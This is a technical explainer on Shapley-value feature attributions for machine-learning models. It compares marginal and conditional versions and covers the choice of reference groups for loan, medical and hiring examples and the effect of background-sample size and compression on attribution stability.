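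In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to chosen values instead of observing that they have those values. Setting them breaks their link with the remaining inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where Y is the output and X with a barred S stands for the inputs outside S. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal Shapley. The argument doesn't require anyone to know whether a high BMI causes high blood pressure. It needs only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

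Janzing and colleagues compare conditional and marginal Shapley values using a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. At the input (1, 1), the prediction exceeds the average by 0.5. Conditional Shapley gives each feature 0.25, while marginal Shapley gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Janzing and colleagues think Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right, and they wrote partly to discourage others from replacing it.

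Lu (2025) claims in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* that both versions go wrong with this kind of data. The example uses the same pair of always-equal features with the model x₁ + x₂. Lu argues that the features should be equally informative and that their marginal attributions, x₁ − ½ and x₂ − ½, are unequal. But these attributions are equal for any input that can occur, because x₁ always equals x₂. Both are 0.5 at (1, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0), and the conditional attributions have the same values.

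In Lu's example, the marginal and conditional attributions differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have zero probability. At (1, 0) the marginal attributions are 0.5 and −0.5, which seems reasonable when one value is above its mean and the other is below. Lu gives conditional attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1, but efficiency requires a sum of 0 because the prediction and the average are both 1. The conditional coalition values are v(∅) = 1, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1, so the Shapley formula gives 1 and −1. Because the two versions differ only at inputs that never occur, the example doesn't show that either fails on inputs that do. The model of Janzing and colleagues is a better test because the two versions differ there on an ordinary input.

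Lu's experiments used text classifiers, and random replacements scored better than conditional ones on three of five datasets. Those scores depend on how the prediction changes when padding replaces the highest-ranked words. The padding doesn't depend on the other words, so this test resembles the intervention that marginal Shapley already assumes.

### Inputs that could never occur

The main objection to marginal draws is that they evaluate the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two, so an input might be (2, 3, 6). To remove the third feature, marginal Shapley keeps the 2 and the 3 and takes the third value from another row, which may give (2, 3, −1). Unlike the woman who lifts well, this row can't exist, yet the attributions depend on the model's output for it.

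This also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22", because the conditional version avoids unrealistic inputs only by requiring another model of how the features are related.

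The objection matters less for the diabetes model than for a neural network, because changing BMI in a linear model has the same effect on the output whether or not the other values are realistic. But correlated features cause a different problem in a linear model, because several sets of coefficients can fit the data about equally well. The table uses the earlier example of two always-equal features, x₁ and x₂, and gives their attributions at (1, 1) for three models that agree on every input that can occur.

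| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Marginal Shapley values differ among the three models. This is an advantage if one of the models is used to decide people's loans, but a disadvantage for a scientist who wants to learn about the features and doesn't particularly care which model the fitting procedure produced.

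### Studying the model or studying the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* bases the choice between them on this, and its title has become the usual summary of the dispute. The paper tests each side with an example.

One experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were then set to their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes placed features that the model barely used near the top.

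The marginal ranking was almost certain to do better in this test. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal attribution. The test confirms that marginal Shapley values describe what happens when someone edits the model's inputs one at a time. It doesn't cover cases where several features change at once, as may happen when a real applicant pays off a debt.

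They used gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. Both rankings did better than chance, but the conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list. When several genes are correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include the true one. Conditional Shapley gives some credit back to the dropped genes, but it also credits genes that are merely correlated with a true one. The ranking is therefore acceptable for choosing candidate genes to test in the laboratory, but a high rank is a poor reason to call a gene a cause.

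The researchers also tried changing the model instead of the distribution. Elastic Net, a method related to Lasso that biologists use more often for this task, spreads its coefficients over correlated features, so marginal Shapley values spread the credit over them too. A different fitting procedure can therefore remove some of the disagreement between marginal and conditional Shapley values.

It is harder to say which version suits a fairness audit. Sundararajan and Najmi see credit for an unused feature as a false alarm. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* treats it as a possible warning that a model relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates, though it acknowledges that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such substitutes. The two positions concern different questions. Marginal Shapley can show whether sex enters the diabetes model's calculation, and it correctly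 gives sex zero credit in that model. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still differ between men and women has to look at the data, and conditional Shapley is one way to do so. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions for prediction tasks based on US census data. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest comparing the two when features are highly correlated.

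## A rejected loan applicant compared with different groups

An analyst who has chosen marginal Shapley still has to choose the references, which can be everyone in the dataset or only a group that suits the question. Merrick and Taly tried both on loans from LendingClub, the peer-to-peer lender.

Their model predicts the risk that a borrower will default on a three-year loan. It uses five features: credit score, address, income, number of recently opened accounts, and debt-to-income ratio. They explained the surprisingly high default score of 0.28 that the model gave a high-income borrower. A lender that accepted only the safest 15% of applications would reject this borrower. In the table, a positive attribution means that the feature raises the predicted risk.

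| References | Mean prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows. Against all applicants, the credit score, income and debt ratio seem to play no part, but against accepted applicants they make up almost a third of the total. Merrick and Taly conclude that someone who saw only the first row would wrongly think these three features were unimportant to the rejection. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007.

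The zeros in the first row are averages of positive and negative values. When Merrick and Taly sorted all the references into five groups, as they did for the Adult Income model, the debt ratio's attribution ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 across the groups, and income's ranged from −0.02 to 0.03.

The first row is also an average over accepted and rejected applicants, so we can work out roughly what a comparison with rejected applicants would show. An appendix table gives the accepted group as 20% of applicants rather than 15%, but either figure leads to about the same result. The mean score of the rejected applicants is

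$$\frac{0.14 - 0.2 \times 0.05}{0.8} \approx 0.16$$

and the same calculation gives recently opened accounts about 0.10, address 0.03 and the other three features roughly zero. Merrick and Taly regard comparisons with other rejected applicants as irrelevant. They are irrelevant to why the lender said no, but they do reveal that this borrower looks riskier than most people the lender rejects, mainly because of the new accounts.

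### Why this rather than that

The case for choosing a comparison group comes from psychology and philosophy. According to norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller set out in 1986, people make sense of a surprising outcome by comparing it with a more normal one. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a request for an explanation has the form "Why P rather than Q?" Merrick and Taly give the example of a student who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+. The student would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

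Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, lists three forms of contrastive questions. A borrower could ask why the lender rejected her rather than accepting her, why it rejected her but accepted her colleague, or why it rejected her this year but accepted her last year. The reference is her colleague in the second question and her own earlier application in the third. In the first, she doesn't specify a reference, so the analyst has to choose among the accepted applicants.

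Rathi's method answers that last kind of question without changing the references. It computes separate attributions for each possible outcome and reports which features counted towards the actual outcome and which counted against the desired one. The outcome and the references are separate choices, but an analyst can change both at once. Pliatsika does this in *We need to explain our explanations*, using an artificial model that selects people to audition for a survival show.

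The model gives each person a "no", a "maybe" or a "yes" based on muscle mass, height and gender. Muscle mass of 50 or less leads to a "no", and more than 100 leads to a "yes". In between, every man gets a "maybe", but a woman gets one only if her height is above 50 on the dataset's invented scale. A woman with muscle mass of 91 and height of 47 gets a "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe".

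When Pliatsika used everyone as the reference group, muscle mass had the largest attribution. Pliatsika then explained only whether the outcome was "maybe", using only people who got a "maybe" as the reference group. In that comparison, muscle mass contributed nothing and gender contributed the most.

We can separate the two changes by explaining the "maybe" outcome in both cases, counting it as 1 and any other outcome as 0. The attributions below follow from the rules and from the frequencies Pliatsika used to create the data.

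| References | Share who get "maybe" | Muscle mass | Height | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| People who got "maybe" | 1 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.57 |

When the woman is compared with everyone, her muscle mass counts in her favour, because it is in the right range for a "maybe" and most people's isn't. The people who got a "maybe" are all in that range too, so replacing their muscle mass with hers doesn't change the model's output.

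The second row averages three kinds of comparison. About 38% of the references are men no taller than 50, and against them gender gets −1. Another 38% are taller men, against whom height and gender get −0.5 each, because changing either alone would have given her a "maybe". The remaining 24% are women taller than 50, and against them height gets −1. The agent would probably find the second row more useful, because the first attributes part of the result to a requirement the contestant already meets.

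### How the total and the signs change

Changing the reference group changes the sum of the attributions by a known amount. Write D₁ and D₂ for two groups. By efficiency, the attributions for each group add up to f(x) minus that group's mean prediction. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels f(x), which leaves

$$\sum_i \phi_i(D_1) - \sum_i \phi_i(D_2) = \mathbb{E}_{D_2}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[f]$$

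Pliatsika states this as a lemma. For the LendingClub borrower, the total is 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 against accepted applicants and 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14 against all applicants. The totals differ by 0.09, which is the difference between the two mean predictions. This would be the same for any other borrower, because the borrower's own score cancels out.

Changing the comparison group changes the sign of the total when the prediction lies between the two group means. A borrower with a default score of 0.10 would have a total of −0.04 against all applicants and 0.05 against accepted ones. The first explanation would mostly describe what makes the borrower safe, and the second what makes the borrower risky.

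Changing the comparison group can change each feature's attribution even when the total stays the same. For example, the model x₁ + x₂ predicts 10 for an applicant with values (5, 5). If one group has feature means of 2 and 8 and another has means of 8 and 2, the mean prediction is also 10 for both groups, so the attributions sum to zero in each case. They are 3 and −3 against the first group and −3 and 3 against the second. In a linear model, a feature's attribution changes sign whenever the applicant's value lies between the two groups' means for that feature.

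Pliatsika writes that comparing a student with an A+ group instead of an F group would invert the signs of the attributions. For a B+ student, the total would change sign, but some features could keep theirs. If the student attended more classes than either group and the model rewards attendance, attendance would probably count in the student's favour in both comparisons.

Such reversals can be large, as in Merrick and Taly's bike rental model. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but its attribution was 140 against a group of references with a mean prediction of 28 and −247 against another group with a mean of 375. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references.

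### References that match the applicant

A rejected applicant may care only about features that can change. The matched reference that Sundararajan and Najmi suggest for lenders gives unchangeable features an attribution of zero, so the explanation could mention getting a high school diploma but not becoming younger. Pliatsika instead suggests leaving unchangeable features out of the list of players.

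However, a matched reference can hide the real reason for a decision. The strict hiring model accepts only men who lift well, so it rejects a woman who doesn't lift well. Compared with an accepted man, she gets −0.5 for gender and −0.5 for lifting ability. If the reference must share her gender, the only one that differs from her is a woman who lifts well. The model rejects that woman too, so both attributions are zero. This explanation correctly gives the applicant nothing to work on, but it doesn't show that the model would reject any woman.

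Doctors have a different reason for matching the comparison group to the person. Pliatsika describes work by Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) on a model that predicts the risk of dying within 15 years. For a 75-year-old man, the general population is clinically irrelevant, so he is compared with people of the same age and sex. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average risk is 10% in the population and 50% among 75-year-old men, and that the patient's risk is 60%. His risk is 50 percentage points above the population average, and Shapley values would attribute much of that difference to age. If he is compared with his peers instead, the difference is only 10 points, all of it attributed to features other than age and sex.

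Peers also make the composite inputs more realistic. With references from the whole population, some composite inputs combine the patient's blood pressure with an age of 20, but with peers every composite input describes a 75-year-old man. However, comparing the patient with peers can't show him how much his age matters, because the reference prediction already includes its effect.

Choosing a reference group by a few features usually changes the distribution of the others. Pliatsika explained a model's prediction that a 28-year-old woman in California earned no more than $50,000. The woman worked full-time for the federal government and had an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification). Education had a much larger attribution when she was compared with full-time federal employees who had at least that degree than when she was compared with the whole population. The narrower group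 was better educated on average, but its averages for other features also differed from the population's. Someone who chose this group to ask about a higher degree would therefore also be comparing her with people who differ in other ways.

### Nearby people with the opposite decision

Accepted applicants can still be very different from the rejected applicant. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) tailor the comparison group to each applicant. Their method, CF-SHAP, computes marginal Shapley values using a background dataset of counterfactuals, which are similar, plausible inputs that the model would treat differently. In the main experiments, these were the 100 training cases closest to the applicant among those with the opposite prediction.

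If these neighbours lie close to the decision boundary, their mean prediction is close to the acceptance threshold. By efficiency, the attributions then add up to roughly the amount by which the applicant missed the threshold. Albini and colleagues also tried moving each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the boundary, which gave very similar results. Other researchers choose references with a neutral prediction, whether or not they resemble the applicant.

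A Shapley value doesn't show an applicant which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean prediction is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so x has an attribution of 2. This prediction is the model's maximum, so raising x further would lower it, but the person might conclude from the attribution that raising x would help. CF-SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature, which is up if the neighbours' mean is above the applicant's value and down if it is below.

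Albini and colleagues tested the method on home equity credit, LendingClub loans and wine quality, with up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions from each dataset. They simulated an applicant who changes only the features with the highest positive attributions, in the suggested direction, until the decision changes. They measured the size of the change in quantiles, so going from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income counts as 0.2. An explanation is better if it leads to a smaller change.

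The table compares CF-SHAP with the strongest alternative, ordinary marginal Shapley with all cases that have the opposite prediction as background data. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP led to an easier change minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one.

| Features the applicant may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
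| LendingClub | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

CF-SHAP beat the alternatives on all three datasets when the applicant could change two or more features. When the applicant could change only one, it did slightly or clearly worse on both credit datasets, so Albini and colleagues' conclusion that it beats the alternatives on all three doesn't hold in that case. The changed inputs from CF-SHAP were also more plausible than those from the other methods, in that they lay closer to real cases.

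The test favours CF-SHAP in two ways. It measures the size of an applicant's changes in quantiles, and CF-SHAP also uses quantiles to find the nearest neighbours. The competing explanations also had to use the same direction of change in each feature for every applicant, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome, while CF-SHAP could vary the direction by applicant. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from these directions rather than the choice of references.

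The results for wine quality suggest that direction matters a lot. When Albini and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours, the score for five features fell from 9.7 to −37.0. The training set has only 3,428 wines, so the 1,000 neighbours must include a large part of the competitor's reference group. The attributions were therefore probably similar, and the directions are a likely cause of the gap. The experiment used simulated applicants, and real people may not put their effort into the features with the highest attributions.

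Tailoring the references also has a theoretical drawback. Linearity generally fails across models, because each model has its own decision boundary and therefore its own neighbours. Albini and colleagues accept this as a necessary consequence of tailoring. Linearity also generally fails with any reference group the analyst selects by the model's predictions, including the accepted applicants in Merrick and Taly's example.

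### An average that nobody has

Kumar and colleagues object to treating the average prediction as the normal outcome. Attributions measured from the average implicitly answer the question "Why this prediction rather than the average one?" But there may be no real case with the average prediction, so nobody who understood the situation would have expected it. For example, the strict hiring model gives every applicant either 0 or 1, but its average output is 0.5.

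Comparing with individual references avoids this difficulty, because each reference is a real applicant with a real prediction. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Merrick and Taly's approach addresses a different question, namely why the explained input got its prediction rather than that of a particular reference. But they point out that the analyst still has to choose the references and the calculation still uses unrealistic composite inputs.

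They also doubt that averaging over every possible contrast is a sensible summary, since people prefer some contrasts to others. Their example, from Lipton, is a beetle with two mutations, either of which is enough to make its wings grow long at a certain temperature. People would name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary on its own.

If the reference is a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. These are the same values as in Shapley's glove market, with the temperature as the left glove. If the reference beetle has both mutations and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets all the credit. So, at least in this case, a suitable reference can give the answer people prefer.

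The objection is stronger when an applicant wants to know what to do. Kumar and colleagues note that, even when the reference is a single accepted applicant, the effect of changing one feature to that person's value is only one of the contributions that the Shapley formula averages. For the woman who doesn't lift well, lifting ability gets −0.5 when she is compared with an accepted man, but improving it alone would not get her hired.

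### Reasons for a credit denial in the United States

American lenders have to make a similar choice of comparison group when they explain a rejection. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the principal reasons for denying credit. Under the regulation's text, which a banker quotes in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to be helpful.

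The version the bureau issued in 2011 described two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system. A lender could find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who had narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It could also use any other method that gave substantially similar results. A lender today would need to check whether later amendments have changed this wording.

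For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods are equivalent to marginal Shapley. Each factor's attribution is the applicant's points minus the group's average points, so the factor with the largest shortfall has the most negative attribution. Comparing the applicant with the two groups can still give different reasons for the rejection, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
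|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 34 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 120 | 27 | 45 |

The main reason for the rejection is the age of the applicant's accounts when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, but it is payment history when the comparison is with all applicants, and account age then comes last. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it shows where the applicant falls short of a passing score. A lender could have used either list of reasons under the 2011 wording.

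## How many background rows are used and which ones

A lender comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones may have 50,000 accepted applicants on file. Using them all is slow because the model has to score a composite input for every reference in every coalition. A model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, so one explanation would require about 51 million scores. Analysts therefore usually use a much smaller background dataset, and they have to decide how many rows to include and which ones.

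The number of background rows affects the chance error in the attributions, and the choice of rows affects which comparison they describe. If the lender's analyst draws 100 of the 50,000 accepted applicants at random, the attributions will differ by chance from those for all 50,000, and the difference will tend to shrink as she adds rows. If she draws only from accepted applicants with high incomes, adding rows still reduces the chance error, but the attributions approach those for a comparison with accepted high earners rather than all accepted applicants.

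### The hour of the day in the bike rental model

The chance error can reverse the sign of an attribution. Merrick and Taly explained their model's prediction of 210 bike rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. With 100 random references, the attributions were −10 for the hour of the day and 8 for whether it was a working day. With the full test set, they were 3 and 1. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the late hour lowered the prediction.

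An analyst can estimate the size of this error from a single run. Marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values for the individual references, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. If the attributions for n random references have a mean of φ̄ and a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

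| Feature | Interval with 100 references | Interval with the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

With 100 references, neither interval shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. (The midpoint of the interval for working day is 5.5 rather than the reported 8, a discrepancy that Merrick and Taly don't explain.)

Because n is under a square root, an interval one-tenth as wide takes about 100 times as many rows. The interval for hour narrowed by that factor, from 51 rentals to 5.1. The test set consists of hourly records for 2012, so it has at most 8,784 rows, or about 88 times as many as the small sample, which is close to the predicted 100.

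Solving the formula for s gives a standard deviation of about 120 rentals for the hour feature, about 40 times the average of 3. Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups, which show where this variation comes from.

| Share of references | Mean prediction | Average attribution to hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 |
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 |
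| 16.5% | 128 | −57 |

9 p.m. raises the prediction a lot compared with very quiet hours and lowers it even more compared with the busiest hours. These large values nearly cancel out in the average, but a small imbalance in the sample is enough to prevent that. If five of 100 references come from the busiest group instead of the quietest, the average falls by about 19 rentals.

The number of rows an analyst needs therefore depends on the feature. For humidity, the interval with the full test set was only ±0.4, which implies a standard deviation of about 20. To get within 5 rentals of the target, an analyst would need about 60 rows for humidity and about 2,300 for hour, so a fixed rule such as "use 100 rows" can't suit both.

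Merrick and Taly calculate their interval for the full test set as if its hours were a sample from a longer period. If the analyst wants the average over only those hours, using all of them leaves no error from the choice of rows.

The same formula can also cover the error from sampling orders of arrival. The analyst draws one or more new random orders for each reference and uses the standard deviation of the resulting estimates. This works if the orders are independent of the references and each estimate is right on average. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that KernelSHAP's regression estimates are right on average, although they saw no sign of bias in practice.

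### Risk factors in hospital records

Another way to measure the chance error is to draw many backgrounds and compare the results. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The patient died in 3,958 of the 44,918 admissions they used. They trained a small neural network to predict death from 21 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood urea nitrogen, and explained its predictions with DeepExplainer, a fast SHAP method for neural networks.

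One study tested backgrounds of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 random rows, drawing 100 backgrounds of each size. For each background, it computed attributions for 13,476 admissions held out of the training data, then ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all these admissions.

The formula above implies that using ten times as many rows should cut the variance of an attribution to a tenth. The variances that Yuan and colleagues report for the 21 variables have a sum about 13 times lower with 1,000 rows than with 100. The reduction ranged from a factor of 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium. They measured the variance of absolute attributions, which doesn't have to follow the formula exactly.

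To compare the rankings, they split each one into quarters and used two measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of variables that both rankings place in a given quarter, divided by the number that at least one of them places there. It ignores the order within the quarter.
- The BLEU score, which comes from machine translation, looks for neighbouring variables that are also neighbours, in the same order, in the other ranking. Yuan and colleagues took the share of neighbouring pairs that match and raised it to the power of ¼.

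If one ranking starts with age, lactate and sodium, and the other with age, sodium and lactate, the Jaccard index for these three features is 1 and the BLEU score is 0. The table gives averages over all pairs of rankings.

| Part of the ranking | BLEU, 100 rows | BLEU, 1,000 rows | Jaccard, 100 rows | Jaccard, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.478 | 0.657 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Second quarter | 0.269 | 0.476 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
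| Third quarter | 0.360 | 0.624 | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.619 | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.993 |

Even with 100 rows, the rankings mostly agree on which variables belong in the top quarter, but they often differ in the order. The power of ¼ inflates the BLEU scores, so a quarter in which only half of the pairs match still scores 0.84. Each quarter has five or six variables, so one matching pair is enough to score at least 0.67. The second quarter's average of 0.269 with 100 rows therefore means that roughly 60% or more of the comparisons had no matching pair in that quarter.

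Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in the middle. Part of this pattern probably comes from their dividing the rankings into quarters, since a variable can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but can leave a middle quarter in either.

These rankings sum attributions over thousands of patients, but that doesn't remove most of the chance error, because every patient in a run shares the same background rows. An unusual background can therefore shift all their attributions in the same direction. The ranking for a single patient is probably even less stable.

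Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as the available computing time allows. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so a trial run with 100 rows can be used to estimate roughly how long 1,000 would take. They studied only one dataset and one neural network, and they did not determine an optimal number of rows.

### When the references are cluster centres

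Instead of adding rows, an analyst can try to represent many rows with a few. K-means, the clustering algorithm that Merrick and Taly used to group attributions, can also group the data rows. The analyst then uses the mean of each group as a reference, weighted by the group's size.

Summarising the background data with k-means can change the attributions being estimated. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂, the data consist of two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the explained input is (1, 1). As in the strict hiring model, each feature gets 0.5 against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), so the marginal attributions are 0.25 each. If k-means puts both rows in one group, the only reference is the group's centre, (0.5, 0.5), and each feature gets 0.375.

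| Reference | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Attribution to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both rows, averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Their centre, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |

Only v(∅) differs between the last two rows. For this model and this input, the marginal attribution to x₁ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_2] - \mathbb{E}[R_1R_2]\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathbb{E}[R_1]\bigr)$$

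where R₁ and R₂ are the reference's values. The centre keeps the average of each feature but loses the covariance, which is the difference between the average product, 0.5, and the product of the averages, 0.25. Half of that lost 0.25 goes to each attribution, which raises it from 0.25 to 0.375.

The error shrinks as the number of groups grows, because the centres lose only the covariance within each group, and it disappears when every row has its own group. But with a fixed number of groups, repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error. In the example, using the centre gives 0.375 for each feature every time. Drawing one of the two rows at random gives either 0.5 or 0, which are both wrong, but the results average to the correct value of 0.25 over many draws.

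Linear models don't have this problem, because the background data affects their attributions only through each feature's mean, and weighted centres have the same mean as the data. The weights matter, though. The credit model described earlier adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income. If nine people in the data earn €20,000 and one earns €120,000, their mean income is €30,000, so an applicant who earns €30,000 gets 0 points for income. If the two centres, €20,000 and €120,000, count equally, the mean becomes €70,000 and the applicant gets −80.

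Analysts may not notice whether the software applies the weights. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Kernel SHAP weighted the centres by group size, while Permutation SHAP, which samples orders in which features are added, treated them equally. The procedure also rounded each value of a centre to the nearest value in the data for that feature. This avoids impossible values such as "half male", but the rounded centre may still combine values that no one person has, and it may differ slightly from the group's mean.

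### Compressed samples

Kernel thinning selects a small set of real rows that represents the whole dataset better than random rows do. It chooses rows so that the averages of the features, and of a broad class of smooth functions of them, stay close to those of the full data. The largest gap between the two averages over that class is the maximum mean discrepancy, which kernel thinning is designed to keep small.

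*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called "compress then explain", which thins the data to a smaller sample and then computes the explanation as usual. The method applies to Shapley values because each coalition value in the marginal version is an average over rows. Baniecki and colleagues prove that replacing the full data with a sample changes a coalition value by at most the model's largest absolute output times the discrepancy between the sample and the full data. One step of the proof seems to require that the possible inputs fill a volume of at most one. This holds for features on a scale from 0 to 1, as in their main experiments, but may not hold for features in their original units.

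The experiments tested the method on neural networks for five datasets, including credit and criminal justice data. The samples contained about √n of the n rows, so 32 rows represented about 1,000. Each experiment was repeated 33 times. The error was the average absolute difference between the attributions computed with the sample and those computed with a much larger background, usually the full validation set. Both kinds of sample were therefore used to approximate the same average over the data.

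Compared with random samples of the same size, thinning reduced the error of Permutation SHAP by 21% to 45% across the five datasets. It reduced the error of Kernel SHAP by 38% to 40% on the four datasets other than Adult Income. Since the error of a random sample falls with the square root of its size, a random sample would need about 2.8 times as many rows to match a 40% reduction, and about 1.6 times as many to match a 21% reduction. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that random sampling typically needs two to three times as many rows as thinning to reach the same error. The errors also varied less between repetitions with thinning.

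Thinning 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second on a personal computer. Explaining about 9,000 predictions with Kernel SHAP took 30 minutes with 128 background rows, roughly a sixtieth of the time it took with the larger background.

Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses a real row as the centre of each group. It didn't consistently make the sample match the data better, and it often increased the errors in the explanations. K-medoids picks centres that are close to the other rows in their groups, which doesn't ensure that the centres together have the same averages as the full data.

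Thinning depends on the distance between rows, and it's not obvious how to measure the distance between categories such as "married" and "widowed". In some of their experiments, Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on its average outcome. They suggest leaving categorical features out of the thinning step as an alternative. Either choice could affect which rows the method selects.

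### The same prediction explained five times

A smaller average error doesn't necessarily make the ranking of the features stable. To test this, Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times with different background samples, usually of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of results. Their models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (another tree ensemble), a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. The next table shows how often two runs for FT-Transformer, using Kernel SHAP and random background rows, disagreed about which three features had the largest absolute attributions.

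| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Changes in which feature ranks third explain much of the disagreement on the small datasets. Two runs ranked different features first in only 4% of comparisons on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes (not the diabetes dataset of Sundararajan and Najmi). On Give Me Some Credit, which is used to predict serious late payment, the figure was 43%. Compressed samples lowered it to 32%, but they did slightly worse than random rows on the other two datasets.

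The model gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the three features that contributed most to this prediction were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. Across the five runs, credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th. An analyst who preferred one of these explanations could rerun the software until it appeared, a risk that Baniecki and colleagues also mention.

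This applicant's top three features varied far more than is typical. For the median applicant in the same data, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant's leading features had similar attributions, with medians of 0.055 for savings, 0.050 for the checking account and 0.042 for the credit amount, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Some changes were larger, and the attribution to the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088.

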